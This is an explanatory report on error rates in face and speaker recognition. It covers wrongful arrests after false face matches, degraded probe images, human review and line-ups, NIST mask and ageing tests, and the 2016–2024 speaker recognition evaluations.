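In a complaint filed in July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine by March 2026. News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reported in June that Dillon's lawyers put the number at more than two dozen since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 in their own complaint.

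These counts include only cases that became public, which can take years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the press first reported her case in April 2026. Other people may never learn that a face search led the police to them. The ACLU's list of cases also leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match.

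An error rate also can't be calculated without knowing how many searches American police run or how many candidates they investigate, and nobody publishes either number. The New York Police Department made 2,878 arrests in its first five years of using face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dividing the 15 errors from across the country by 2,878 would not give an error rate, because one force made all of those arrests and nobody has checked how many of the people arrested were the right ones.

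Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would depend on police work as much as on the software, because a false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if an investigator accepts it and fails to find the evidence against it. Most of the known cases involve Black people. Possible reasons include higher false match rates for Black people, which tests find even on good images, the makeup of mugshot galleries, and the choice of crimes that police investigate with face recognition. The known cases don't show how much, if at all, each of these contributes.

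### How a poor image promotes a stranger

A network computes an embedding from whatever is in the picture. Blur and low resolution remove details that distinguish the person from others, and an unusual angle or a shadow changes what remains. This moves the probe's embedding away from that of the person's portrait, which lowers the similarity score between the two, and can also move it towards other people's. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that a stranger may rank first because of an incidental resemblance, such as the same expression, a beard or similar lighting.

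In a large gallery, a stranger can rank first just because a person's score against their own portrait falls. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.06, and that a sharp photograph of a man scores 0.70 against his own portrait. He will rank first in a gallery of any realistic size. If blur reduces his score to 0.30, he will still almost always rank first among 10,000 people, because a stranger reaches 0.30 only about once in 3.5 million comparisons. But in a gallery of 38.5 million images, about eleven strangers would score higher than he does.

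If the man is not in that gallery, the highest score will typically be a stranger's, at about 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the stranger, but it would also remove the man himself if he were enrolled. Without a threshold, the software puts the stranger at the top of the list, and nothing in the ranking distinguishes this search from a successful one.

Reporting a search result as a "93% match" is misleading because it makes a similarity score look like a probability. The probability that the candidate is the culprit depends on how many other people would score as high and on whether the culprit is in the gallery. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the probability is zero regardless of the score.

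### Thirty ways to change a face image

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; "OOD" stands for "out of distribution") measured how much image problems reduce accuracy on pairs of photographs. The researchers took 6,000 pairs from LFW, the set of news photographs, and applied 20 kinds of corruption and 10 changes of appearance, each at five levels of severity. They tested 19 publicly available networks and three commercial services. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two of the networks classified correctly, averaged over the five levels. It also shows how often the Chinese company Tencent's service refused to process the images and how accurate it was on the rest.

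| Corruption | AdaFace | ArcFace | Tencent: refused | Tencent: accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.5 | 0 | 99.8 |
| Brightness | 99.7 | 99.1 | 0.7 | 99.6 |
| Pixelation | 99.8 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| Motion blur | 94.1 | 95.0 | 1.2 | 98.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 87.3 | 88.3 | 5.6 | 96.8 |
| Random objects covering the face | 98.4 | 94.6 | 40.4 | 98.8 |
| Shot noise (random specks) | 86.7 | 93.0 | 63.1 | 93.6 |

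Guessing would give 50%, so 87% is a poor result. Out-of-focus blur raised AdaFace's error rate from about 0.2% to 12.7%. Accuracy on clean images also did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones. The TopoFR network beat ArcFace on the clean pairs, by 99.8% to 99.5%, but averaged 92.5% on the corrupted ones against ArcFace's 95.2%. A police force that used a ranking based on good portraits could therefore choose the worse product for surveillance images.

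Kang and colleagues count refusals as failures, which lowers the three services' average accuracy on corrupted images to between 64% and 79%. Counting them this way makes sense for building access, where a refusal can lock someone out, but in a suspect search a refusal is the safer outcome because a system that rejects an image cannot return a stranger's name. According to the ACLU, the training materials for FACES state that poor images give unreliable results but set no numeric limit on quality.

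The changes of appearance had less effect. AdaFace's accuracy was between 96.5% and 96.8% for all eight changes that the researchers made with one generative editing tool, including turning the head, opening the mouth and closing the eyes. It was above 99% for glasses, fringes and make-up, which they added by other methods. Eight such different changes are unlikely to be equally hard for the system, so much of the drop probably comes from the tool altering the face beyond the intended edit. The small effect of turning the head in this test is therefore weak evidence that real surveillance angles are harmless.

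These tests all compare pairs of face images. In a search of millions of faces, a drop of a few percentage points in pair accuracy can correspond to a much larger change in who is ranked first.

### Searching with a blurred probe

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) tested searches directly in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, using mugshots of 12,926 Black men from the MORPH research collection. They used the most recent photographs of 2,123 of the men as probes and ran each search twice, once with older photographs of the man in the gallery and once without them. They then repeated the searches with degraded probes. The moderate versions had either Gaussian blur or a resolution of 18 by 18 pixels, and the severe version had a resolution of 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes.

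For each search, the software had to decide whether the man was in the gallery. The researchers applied two thresholds to AdaFace's scores. The fixed threshold, 0.495, worked best on the original mugshots. The adjusted threshold equalised the two error rates at each level of quality. An operator could not use it, because finding it requires knowing the right answers in advance. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with two photographs of each man in the gallery.

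| Probe | Fixed: man present | Fixed: man absent | Adjusted: man present | Adjusted: man absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Moderate blur | 33.0 | 100 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 33.0 | 100 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.9 | 100 | 64.4 | 65.1 |

With the fixed threshold, degrading the probe image caused almost no false positives, but the software missed nearly everyone who was in the gallery. Such misses are safe for innocent people, but they give investigators a strong reason to lower the threshold or do without one. British police forces similarly objected when a stricter threshold gave them fewer leads. Adjusting the threshold to 0.322 for the worst images let the software find about two-thirds of the men who were in the gallery, but it also returned a stranger in 35% of the searches for men who were not.

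Even when the decision that a man was in the gallery was correct, the top match was sometimes someone else. With the worst probes, the right man ranked first in only 66% to 84% of these searches, depending on the gallery.

The gallery images in this experiment were all good, but other galleries can include poor ones, especially when companies collect the images from the internet. Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier studies, including their own, in which systems with near-perfect accuracy on good images had false positive identification rates (FPIRs) above 20% and large demographic differentials when the probe, the gallery or both were poor.

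### Predicting whether the person is in the gallery

The wrongful arrests would be less likely if software could report that the culprit is probably not in the gallery. Bhatta and colleagues proposed checking for this with other photographs of the top-ranked person. If he is the person in the probe, his other photographs should also rank near the top. If he is a stranger who came first because of similar lighting, his other photographs will probably lack that resemblance and rank lower. The researchers trained a small neural network to use the ranks of three additional photographs to distinguish the two cases.

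On mugshots of Black men from MORPH, using AdaFace embeddings, the method was right in 97.7% of searches. Its accuracy was 97.4% with blurred probes and 93.3% with low-resolution ones. A score threshold was right in only 71.4% of searches with the original mugshots, but it was a weak baseline. Pangelinan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier study, used the same collection and the same type of network and reached over 99% on original mugshots with a well-chosen threshold.

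The method works only if the gallery holds at least two photographs of the candidate. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, so an operator would have to know which kind of damage a probe has. With FaceNet, an older network, the method did no better than chance on low-resolution probes.

Pangelinan and colleagues tested a different signal that needs no such training. They ran each search through ten versions of AdaFace, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and counted a person as a match if all ten ranked that person first. The right person should rank first in every version, while the accidents that make a stranger score highly should differ between versions.

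On original mugshots, this rule was slightly worse than a threshold because all ten versions matched the same stranger in about 6% of searches for absent men. On degraded probes, it made about as many correct decisions as the adjusted threshold without needing adjustment, but it made different errors. With the worst probes and two photographs of each man in the gallery, the rule accepted 33% of searches for men who were present and 1.6% of searches for men who were absent. The threshold accepted 64% and 35%, respectively.

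The share of returned names that would be correct depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery, which the investigator doesn't know.

| Method, with 14-by-14-pixel probes | Culprit in the gallery in half of searches | Culprit in the gallery in one search in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted threshold | 43–54% | 11–14% |
| Ten versions agree | 93–94% | 68–69% |

The agreement rule produces fewer but much better leads. Even so, if culprits are rarely in the gallery, almost a third of the names the rule produces would be wrong.

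It is unclear whether this advantage would hold in a police gallery. The largest gallery in the experiment had 51,704 images, and FACES has about 745 times as many. A gallery that large is more likely to contain a real lookalike whom all ten versions would put first. The experiment showed no sign of this at the gallery sizes it tested. On original mugshots, the rule correctly rejected 91.7% of men absent from the gallery when it held 2,500 men, and 93.9% when it held 12,500. But the versions had the same design and training data, so they may share weaknesses that only a larger gallery would reveal. The experiment also did not combine blur, shadow and awkward angles, as real surveillance images do.

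### Can a reviewer spot the wrong face?

Police policies usually rely on a person to check the candidates. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, a study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, measured how well people do this. The researchers started with about 9 million comparisons between good photographs of different people and picked pairs that four commercial algorithms would wrongly accept. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided.

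The pairs of strangers came from three ranges of similarity. In the lowest range, which an algorithm would accept at a false match rate (FMR) between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, volunteers mistook 8.5% of the pairs for the same person. In the highest range, with an FMR between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they mistook 21%. They also recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person, so their checks would have discarded a third of the correct matches.

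In the highest range, the error rate also varied nearly twofold between algorithms. Some algorithms may make mistakes that are easier for people to catch, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that range, so a single unusual pair could account for much of the difference. Showing the same pairs to more volunteers would not solve this problem.

A reviewer who rejects about four in five strangers is a useful safeguard. But police searches are probably harder, because the closest stranger in a gallery of 38.5 million good images is roughly a 1-in-38-million lookalike, much more similar than the hardest pairs in the study. Surveillance images also hide details that might show the two people are different. Unlike the volunteers, an officer may see "93%" next to the face before judging the match. The ACLU says that even professional examiners have averaged error rates of about 30% on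 simulated searches, but it does not name the study behind that figure.

A reviewer has more chances to make a mistake with a list of candidates than with a single pair of images, so a success rate measured on single pairs cannot simply be applied to a list. Suppose the culprit is absent and the software returns 20 strangers. If the reviewer accepted each one with a probability of 8.5%, independently of the others, the reviewer would accept at least one 83% of the time. This overstates the risk, because real decisions are not independent and lower-ranked strangers may be easier to reject.

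### Why the line-up agrees with the software

In more than half of the 15 cases that the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up. These identifications depend on the software's match, though police may regard them as independent confirmation. The software returned the candidate because he resembles the culprit, or at least the culprit's picture. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the candidate, and they usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit accurately therefore has good reason to choose the innocent candidate.

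The value of a witness's choice as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the suspect is guilty:

odds of guilt after = odds before × P(chosen | guilty) / P(chosen | innocent)

Suppose, for illustration, that a witness would choose a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. The witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six, raising a 20% chance of guilt to 60%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would choose 50% of the time, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance from 20% to 23%. The same effect weakens the evidence when an officer compares the probe with more pictures of the candidate, as the Fargo detective did with Lipps's licence and social media photographs.

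A second witness adds little evidence if both witnesses respond to the same resemblance. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes a case in which face recognition software reported an "85 percent match" between a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville and Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away. Police showed a line-up to the car's buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, although time cards showed he was at work during the sale. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the line-up is the only other investigative step Reason could identify.

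Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face. Time cards, bank records and licence plate data could all have shown that the candidate was somewhere else. Jacksonville Beach's written policy already barred officers from acting solely on a search result, but according to the ACLU it did not specify what further evidence they needed. Detroit and Indiana have a more specific rule prohibiting arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up.

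In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had him arrested. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

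## Faces that change over time: pandemic masks and ageing

A person's face can look different after enrolment, so that even a good picture no longer resembles the stored one. In spring 2020, a large part of the world's population began wearing masks against COVID-19 within weeks. Ageing changes everyone's face over years. Both are natural shifts, unlike a mask worn to avoid recognition, and both can raise a system's error rates even when its software and threshold stay the same.

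### Masks drawn on old photographs

NIST could measure the effect of masks quickly because it already had millions of photographs and the algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 of these verification algorithms. The reference images were about a million unmasked portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and the probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers at the US border. Software located the main facial points in each border picture and drew a single-colour mask over the face. The test imitates a checkpoint where a masked traveller is compared with an earlier passport or visa photograph.

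The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 on unmasked pictures and used the same threshold for masked ones. The masked and unmasked versions of each picture showed the same traveller in the same light, so any difference in the error rate came from the mask.

The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR), in per cent, for five of the algorithms. The first three masks are light blue and as wide as the face.

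| Algorithm | No mask | Mask below the nose | Mask over the nose | Mask up to the eyes | Round blue mask over the nose | Wide black mask over the nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Imperial College London | 0.6 | 3.2 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 7.8 | 15.1 |
| Dahua | 0.4 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 20.3 | not tested | 11.9 |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0 | 7.9 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
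| Idemia | 1.1 | 20.5 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.0 |

Deepglint's algorithm had the lowest FNMR in the test with each of these masks. It failed to match only about 5% of mated pairs, which is impressive given that the largest mask hides around 70% of the face. But many algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones. The median algorithm's FNMR rose about 10-fold with the mask below the nose, 25-fold with the mask in its usual position and 36-fold with the mask near the eyes.

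An algorithm's performance on unmasked faces poorly predicted its performance on masked ones. One algorithm from Anke Investments rejected 0.6% of unmasked travellers, and one from Canon's Beijing subsidiary rejected 2.5%. With the usual wide blue mask, Anke's rejected 32% and Canon's rejected 17%.

Wide masks produced about twice as many false non-matches as rounder N95-type masks, which cover less of the face. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, though Dahua's did better with black. Ngan and colleagues do not know why colour matters. Camera exposure can't be the reason in this test, because software added the masks to existing photos.

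People rejected at a gate or door can usually try again. If each attempt failed independently 5% of the time, only 0.25% of people would fail twice. Retrying helps when a turned head or passing expression caused the first failure. But a mask is still there on the second attempt, so the same people may fail again, and the share who fail both times may stay close to 5%. Asking people to pull the mask below the nose briefly would help more, which is why NIST tested that position.

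### Why a mask changes the score

A network trained on whole faces learns whatever combination of features separates the people in its training set. If those people are not wearing masks, training does not discourage it from relying on the nose and mouth. When a mask covers them, the network still computes a full embedding, but part of that embedding describes the mask instead of the face.

A mask can also cause errors before the network computes the embedding. It hides the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which are three of the five landmarks that the OpenCV program described earlier uses to align each face. If the software estimates their positions wrongly, it crops the picture badly, which distorts the eye region as well. Some algorithms fail to find a face at all. NIST treats these failures as comparisons with a low score, so they raise the FNMR and slightly lower the FMR.

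In a simplified model of how masks affect similarity scores, one part of the embedding comes from the upper face and another from the lower face, and the lower part supplies a share *a* of the embedding's squared length. Two unmasked photographs of the same person have a cosine similarity of 1, and photographs of two strangers have a similarity of 0. A mask replaces the lower part with numbers that depend only on the mask and don't resemble those from anyone's face.

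| Photographs | Score for one person | Score for two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither masked | 1 | 0 |
| One masked | 1 − *a* | 0 |
| Both in the same kind of mask | 1 | *a* |

NIST's first study found that when one of the two photographs shows a masked face, similarity scores fall if both show the same person but do not rise if they show different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) rose steeply, while the false match rate (FMR) usually fell slightly, by less than a factor of two. An old system used on masked travellers therefore becomes less convenient but no less secure.

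The case in the last row of the table, with masks in both photographs, is more dangerous. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) also drew masks on the reference portraits in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, a follow-up from November of that year. An airport could face this case if it enrolled a masked passenger at check-in and compared later masked pictures of the passenger with that image. Many algorithms had a lower FNMR than with one masked photograph, but for most of them the FMR was 10 to 100 times higher than with bare faces.

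Even a modest *a* can produce such a large increase. In the normal model used earlier for demographic groups, raising strangers' scores by about 0.55 standard deviations multiplies an FMR of 1 in 100,000 by 10, and raising them by 1.2 multiplies it by 100. An operator would have difficulty noticing the increase, because fewer passengers would complain of being rejected and false matches only come to light if an impostor tries the system and is caught.

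### How much developers recovered

The November study covered 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020, when they could expect NIST to test them on masked faces. With masks on the probes, their median FNMR was about 25% lower than that of the earlier algorithms. For example, if an algorithm rejected 1% of unmasked travellers and 20% of masked ones, a 25% reduction would lower the masked rate to 15%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to masks. Some of the improvement may reflect differences between developers, since the two groups of algorithms came from partly different ones.

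Some developers did far better and cut their masked FNMR by up to a factor of 10, but the best results hardly changed. The leading algorithms in November rejected 0.3% to 0.5% of unmasked travellers and 2.4% to 5% of masked ones, and Deepglint's algorithm from 2019 had already achieved 2.4% with a mask in the usual position. Most of the progress in those eight months came from other developers catching up. Ngan and colleagues judged the masked results comparable to the best unmasked results of mid-2017, about three years earlier.

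Developers did not tell NIST what they had changed or which algorithms they had designed to handle masks. Ngan and colleagues sketch one possible design. A detector first decides whether the person is wearing a mask. The software computes two templates from a bare face, one for the whole face and one for the region around the eyes, but only an eye-region template from a masked face. It compares whole-face templates if neither person is masked and eye-region templates otherwise. In the simplified model, comparing only the eye region leaves out the part of the embedding that describes cloth, so masks no longer lower mated scores or cause strangers to match.

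Two of the algorithms, from Idemia and the Chinese company Pensees, had roughly the same FMR for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs, so their operators could keep a single threshold. Idemia had submitted the worst algorithm in the table above only a year earlier, so a vendor's past result on masks is a poor guide to how its current product performs.

Using only the eye region leaves fewer features to tell similar people apart. In the workshop slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) quotes Apple's caveat about its Face ID phone lock. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million but says a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and more likely still for these groups if the phone is set to work with a mask.

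### Drawn masks and worn masks

NIST's mask studies used about 3.2 million mated comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the sampling error for an FNMR of 5% would be about 0.01 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether a drawn mask affects the software in the same way as a real one.

The drawn masks fitted each face, had no pattern or logo, and never slipped. Real masks also affect the camera. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the brightness of the scene, so a black mask may make them overexpose the skin around the eyes, and a white one may make them underexpose it. Some cameras detect a face before focusing and may fail to detect a masked one. The studies also did not examine how masks interact with glasses or whether they affect some demographic groups more than others.

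Most of the omitted factors would make recognition harder in real conditions than in the test. Error rates should still rise as the mask covers more of the nose, because the camera sees less of the face. The exact rates may differ, and Ngan and colleagues advise operators to test their own algorithm on pictures from their own cameras of people wearing real masks.

### The photograph in the gallery gets older

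A system computes a person's template once, from the enrolment photograph, and the template then stays fixed while the face goes on changing. Mated scores fall as the gap between the two photographs grows. Scores between strangers have no such reason to change, so ageing mainly causes false non-matches. If w(t) is the share of mated comparisons in which the enrolment photograph is t years old, then

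FNMR = Σ w(t) · FNMR(t)

The software determines FNMR(t), but the values of w(t) change with the calendar date. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose the threshold is 0.50 and mated scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Their average starts at 0.70 and falls by 0.01 a year for adults and 0.02 a year for children.

| Age of the enrolment photograph | Average score, adults | FNMR, adults | Average score, children | FNMR, children |
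|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.70 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 0.65 | 3.0% | 0.60 | 10.6% |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 10.6% | 0.50 | 50% |

The average score falls steadily, but the FNMR rises faster and faster because more scores lie near the threshold as the average approaches it. Suppose an identity card scheme for adults uses this software and each photograph lasts ten years. A test on new photographs would give an FNMR of 0.6%. Once photographs of every age up to ten years are equally common, the FNMR would be about 3.9%. If everyone had enrolled in the launch year, then without any change to the software, it would rise to 10.6% just before the first renewals and then fall again.

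Tests often cover only the first row, as the National Physical Laboratory's did when it enrolled its volunteers with same-day portraits. NIST also tests longer gaps. NIST (2021) describes searches of a gallery of 3 million with probe mugshots up to 18 years newer than the person's first photograph. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson present more recent results from pictures of air travellers entering the United States. They ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million photographs, using photographs from 10 to 15 years later. They balanced the searches by sex, age group and time gap, so the results for teenagers are based on as much data as those for adults.

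People who were between 30 and 60 at enrolment were the easiest to recognise ten years later. Beyond ten years, misses increased only slowly. Men were easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. The slides highlight one group in which an algorithm from Clearview AI, submitted in February 2024, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males after ten years. This group was presumably teenagers, since the algorithm missed more males than females. Some other algorithms did much better on the same searches.

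A long gap between photographs need not be a problem for an adult. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs of himself. Current algorithms ranked his portrait first, with a high score, when the search used his 2021 driving licence photograph. This is a single case and doesn't show average performance. In the same slides, he lists conditions under which a search can be expected to succeed, including that the gallery photograph is no more than "X years old", but he doesn't specify X. The results above suggest that X would have to be much smaller for a boy of 13 than for a man of 40.

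Whether anyone notices the decline depends on the application. People who can't get through a door complain, and the operator can count the rejections. When a watch-list camera misses someone because the custody photograph is twelve years old, the system's log looks the same as if the person had never walked past.

### Children

Children's faces change faster than adults' because they are growing, which lowers their mated scores. In the 2019 NIST tests, children also had more false matches than young adults, so their non-mated scores are higher. No change of threshold can correct both the false matches and the false non-matches.

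A network could in principle learn which features survive growth, but training it would require reliably labelled photographs of the same children over many years. Such data are scarce, and public training collections consist largely of celebrities, most of them adults. In *Challenges in Biometrics*, Schuckers (2026) describes one of the few efforts to follow children over time. Her centre recorded the faces and other biometrics of 364 people aged 4 to 18 twice a year over nine and a half years, missing four sessions because of the pandemic. A second collection covers 32 infants and toddlers over two years.

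A few hundred children are useful for testing but far too few to train a network from scratch. The number is small even for testing at strict thresholds. Comparing 364 children with one another gives about 66,000 pairs of different children, and at an FMR of 1 in a million we would expect no false matches among them. Schuckers evaluates two commercial face recognition products at a much looser FMR of 1 in 1,000 and tracks how well they recognise children enrolled at different ages.

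The problem matters in practice because schools and governments already enrol children in biometric systems. According to Schuckers, schools in Britain, France and Belgium use biometrics for meals, libraries and attendance. A school can take a new photograph every year to keep the age gap between images short, but a border agency checking a child against an old passport photograph cannot. An error rate measured on adult travellers would be a poor estimate of the error rate for such children.

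### The cost of keeping an old algorithm

An operator that changes nothing may see its error rates rise as the people in its gallery age, and may also fall further behind the accuracy available elsewhere as other developers' software improves. Grother names the use of legacy algorithms as a risk and lists long-term ageing, children, injury and very poor images among the main remaining sources of error.

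He illustrates the progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. For each algorithm, the slides give the share of photo pairs of different people that would score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

| Algorithm | Year | Stranger pairs scoring as high |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent | 2014 | 48% |
| NEC | 2014 | 0.2% |
| Idemia | 2024 | fewer than 1 in 2 million |
| Paravision | 2025 | fewer than 1 in 2 million |

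Cogent's algorithm gave the two pictures of John Lennon about the same similarity score as a typical pair of strangers. NEC's score was more informative but still too low to pass any strict threshold. This example may overstate how well the newer algorithms perform, though, because their training data may well have included pictures of Lennon.

Grother and colleagues compare successive versions of software from the American developer Rank One Computing. They searched a database of 1.6 million people, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people not in the database returned a match. The 2018 version missed 31% of the people it should have found, and the 2023 version missed under 0.3%. An agency still using the 2018 version in 2023 would have missed about a hundred times as many people as one that had upgraded. Few products can have improved this much, because the best ones were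 already far more accurate in 2018.

Upgrading to a new algorithm means replacing the stored templates, because each network produces its own kind of embedding and there is no standard format. The operator has to compute new templates from the original photographs, and if it kept only the old templates, it has to enrol everyone again. Computing time is a minor obstacle. Algorithms in the slides take 0.5 and 1.4 seconds per template. At those speeds, one processor would need between 110 and 308 days to process the 19 million custody photographs in Britain's Police National Database, and a hundred processors would need one to three days. Contracts are often a bigger obstacle, and Grother and colleagues recommend ones that allow for regular upgrades.

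The operator also has to calibrate a new threshold, preferably on pairs of photographs taken as far apart in time as those in its own gallery.

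## Voices, fingerprints and irises: new languages, channels and sensors

Speaker recognition decides whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. A voice reaches the software through a microphone, often a phone network, and a codec, which compresses the sound. The person may also speak a different language than at enrolment. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, and in several rounds it deliberately chose test recordings that differ from the training data.

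### From a recording to a score

*The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical baseline system. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, measures each frame's energy in 64 frequency bands and drops the frames without speech. A neural network processes the remaining frames, then computes the mean and standard deviation of its outputs over the whole recording, so a recording of any length produces a list of numbers of fixed length. A further layer reduces this list to an embedding of 512 numbers. The developers trained the network to tell nearly 14,000 speakers apart, much as face recognition developers train a network to identify people.

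Many speaker systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, but this baseline uses probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). PLDA treats an embedding as the sum of a part that stays the same for one speaker and a part that varies between that speaker's recordings. It estimates the variance of both parts from labelled recordings and then computes

score = ln [ P(recordings | same speaker) / P(recordings | different speakers) ]

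A score of 4.6 means the recordings are about 100 times more probable if they come from one person than if they come from two. Unlike a face similarity score, this number can be interpreted without knowing which algorithm produced it, but only if the variances are still right for the recordings in use.

NIST checks this by fixing the threshold in advance. In one of the two settings it used in 2021, 1% of comparisons are mated and both kinds of error are equally costly. The best threshold for accurate scores is then ln 99, or about 4.6, and the cost is

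cost = FNMR + 99 × FMR

A system that rejects everyone has a cost of 1. NIST reports the actual cost at the fixed threshold and the minimum cost at the best threshold for the test data. A large gap between the two means that the system is poorly calibrated and separates speakers better than its actual cost suggests.

A phone call sampled 8,000 times a second contains no frequencies above 4,000 Hz, while audio from a video sampled at twice that rate contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Codecs remove further detail, and background noise adds other sounds to the recording. Switching languages changes the mix of speech sounds that the network averages. Illness and ageing change the voice itself. With a short recording, the average covers fewer frames, so it depends more on which words the person said.

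### English training, Cantonese and Tagalog tests

In 2016 NIST tested speaker recognition systems on phone calls in Cantonese and Tagalog that it had obtained from outside North America. *KU-ISPL Speaker Recognition Systems under Language mismatch condition* (Shon and Ko, 2017) describes the training data as English. *The 2016 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Kheyrkhah and colleagues) reports that 43 teams submitted results. Each team also received labelled calls from 20 speakers of two other languages, Cebuano and Mandarin, and 2,472 unlabelled calls, most of them in the test languages.

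Performance appeared to be much worse than in NIST's tests of 2010 and 2012, though the comparison is rough because the language, phone networks and length of the recordings had all changed. Errors were more common in Tagalog than in Cantonese, and Sadjadi and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect an older phone network. Error rates were lower when a call came from the same phone number as the enrolment call, but they were still fairly high, so the phone line was not the only problem.

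Recording length had a clearer effect. For the best system, errors rose sharply when the test recording shrank from 30 seconds of speech to 20, and again from 20 to 10. Beyond 40 seconds, more speech made little difference. Calibration also got worse as recordings got shorter, so a threshold chosen on long recordings would be wrong for short ones.

### Phone calls against videos

*Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 evaluation as the latest in NIST's series. The recordings come from phone calls and videos, and contain Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. In some comparisons, the person speaks one language at enrolment and another in the test. Enrolment recordings have 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech, and test recordings have about 5 to 60 seconds.

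Low error on a familiar benchmark did not predict low error on this test. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) evaluated a public network trained on YouTube recordings of about 111,000 people. The network's equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the FNMR and the FMR are equal, was 0.76% on VoxCeleb1, which also uses sound from online videos. On the 2024 evaluation, the EER was 8.06%, even though the network had since been trained further on phone calls. The two tests differ in so many ways that no single shift explains the tenfold increase.

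*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, breaks down the results by type of comparison. The table gives the EER, in per cent, of two systems that each combine several networks. The same team built both. It trained the first only on data that NIST had specified, and added more data for the second, including many more videos and phone calls from about 400 speakers of Tunisian Arabic.

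| Comparisons | NIST's training data | With additional data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.85 | 3.37 |
| Both phone calls or both videos | 4.68 | 2.98 |
| Phone call against video | 6.51 | 3.77 |
| Same language | 5.37 | 3.16 |
| Different languages | 5.83 | 3.59 |

Mixing phone calls with videos reduced accuracy more than mixing languages did. The gap was wider at NIST's stricter thresholds, where mixing sources raised the actual cost by 46% to 47% and mixing languages raised it by 5% to 12%. Adding data reduced errors everywhere but hardly changed the percentage by which mixing sources increased them. Both language rows contain languages that were rare in the first system's training data, so the difference between them reflects the effect of switching languages, not the effect of a language being rare in training. The small difference therefore does not show that language is unimportant.

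Even the better EER is high for a security system, since it means accepting about one stranger in thirty. Adding a second biometric lowers the EER. In comparisons where the system also had a picture and a video of the person, Villalba and colleagues report 4.18% for the voice alone, 2.07% for the face alone and 0.83% for both together.

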